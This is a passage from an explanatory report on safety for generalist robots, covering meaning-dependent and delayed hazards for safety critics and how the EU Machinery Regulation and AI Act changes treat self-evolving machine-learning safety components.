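Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that robots with many different tasks will face many hazards that depend on meaning. For example, turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach and ammonia, but doesn't say so. Engineers can usually define the failure set for collisions and falls in terms of physical states, but for hazards that depend on meaning, it is extremely hard to define a suitable state and infeasible to list all the constraints.

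These hazards also tend to cause harm after a delay. If a robot leaves a blanket on a space heater, a fire may start an hour after the robot has left the room. A critic with a one-second horizon would score the movement as safe, and the movement would also be labelled safe in the training data unless someone traced the fire back to it.

A team that wants to test a critic on such hazards therefore needs labels based on information outside the robot's log, such as the person's allergies, the maintenance schedule or what the user meant. The critic needs the same information as an input, or it will have the same problem as with the opaque bottle. Some of this information may come from the robot's past. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues give the example of a container whose lid someone loosened earlier, which makes some ways of lifting it unsafe. Other information requires new sensors. For example,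 a robot may need to detect odours to avoid serving spoiled milk.

Current robot data contain few such cases, and recording dangerous failures could put people at risk. The paper recommends evaluating continuously instead of testing once before release. It also recommends grading failures by severity, because ten spilled drinks and ten allergic reactions would give the same failure rate. The paper is a research agenda and does not measure how well any existing critic handles these hazards.

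### What European machinery law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers robot arms and warehouse robots. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes ordinary road vehicles and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, so it would not cover most of the systems discussed so far. It defines hazards in terms of injury and damage to health, so a critic that keeps an arm from hitting a person would probably have a safety function under the regulation, but one that prevents spilled sweets would not.

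The regulation has special entries for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and for machines with such systems built in. A safety component can consist of software alone if its maker sells it separately. According to a summary by the European Parliament, these categories require an assessment by a third party. A category with a serious inherent risk can get onto this list because harmonised standards are missing or because existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain. (Harmonised standards are European technical standards that manufacturers can follow to show that they comply with the law.)

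It is unclear whether a critic whose weights stay fixed after training counts as self-evolving, because the regulation's definitions don't include the term. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that most machine learning components will count, since their behaviour evolved during training. On a narrower reading, only a system that keeps learning during use would count. The regulation's references to a machine's "learning phase" and to its intended evolution after sale give this reading some support. Intertek also has a commercial interest in the broader reading, because more products would then need outside assessment.

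Whichever reading prevails, the manufacturer has to carry out a risk assessment. It must define the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, and estimate how likely and how severe the injuries could be. For control systems, the regulation also requires that:

- errors in the system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations;
- the risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and learning does not change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard;
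- a self-evolving machine does not act outside its defined task and movement space;
- people can correct a self-evolving machine at any time to keep it safe.

These requirements set no maximum false-safe rate and don't specify whether the manufacturer should use scenario tests, statistical bounds or formal proofs. A false-safe rate alone would not be enough for the risk assessment. If an arm's safety filter has to stop ten hazardous movements a day and misses 5% of them, about 180 get through each year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how badly those movements could injure someone and on what other protection the machine has.

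Read literally, the requirement about errors in logic would rule out any critic whose mistakes could injure someone, unless another safeguard, such as a fence or a limit on force, prevented the injury. But if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the regulation requires the manufacturer only to come as close to it as possible. The requirement for a defined task is also hard to meet for the robots that Sinha, Dixit and colleagues have in mind, because their main selling point is that they can do almost anything.

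In July 2026, the European Union adopted a regulation that changes how its AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* explains that the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, so in principle manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under that act. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements should apply by 2 August 2028 and will include monitoring after sale, for which the Commission must publish guidance and a template plan by 2 September 2027.

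Until harmonised standards are available, manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to consider the state of science and technology as well, to avoid liability. Research on critics could therefore affect what counts as adequate evidence, even though the regulation names no particular method. In March 2026, the Council of the European Union was considering a proposal to amend the regulation's rules on digitalisation and common specifications.

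The regulation requires self-evolving machines to be able to record data on their safety software's decisions, and these data must remain available for one year. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years. Both records are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority asks, so researchers may never see them. The Commission also considers accidents and serious "close calls" when it decides which kinds of machine need stricter assessment. But the regulation doesn't define "close call", so different countries may count different events.
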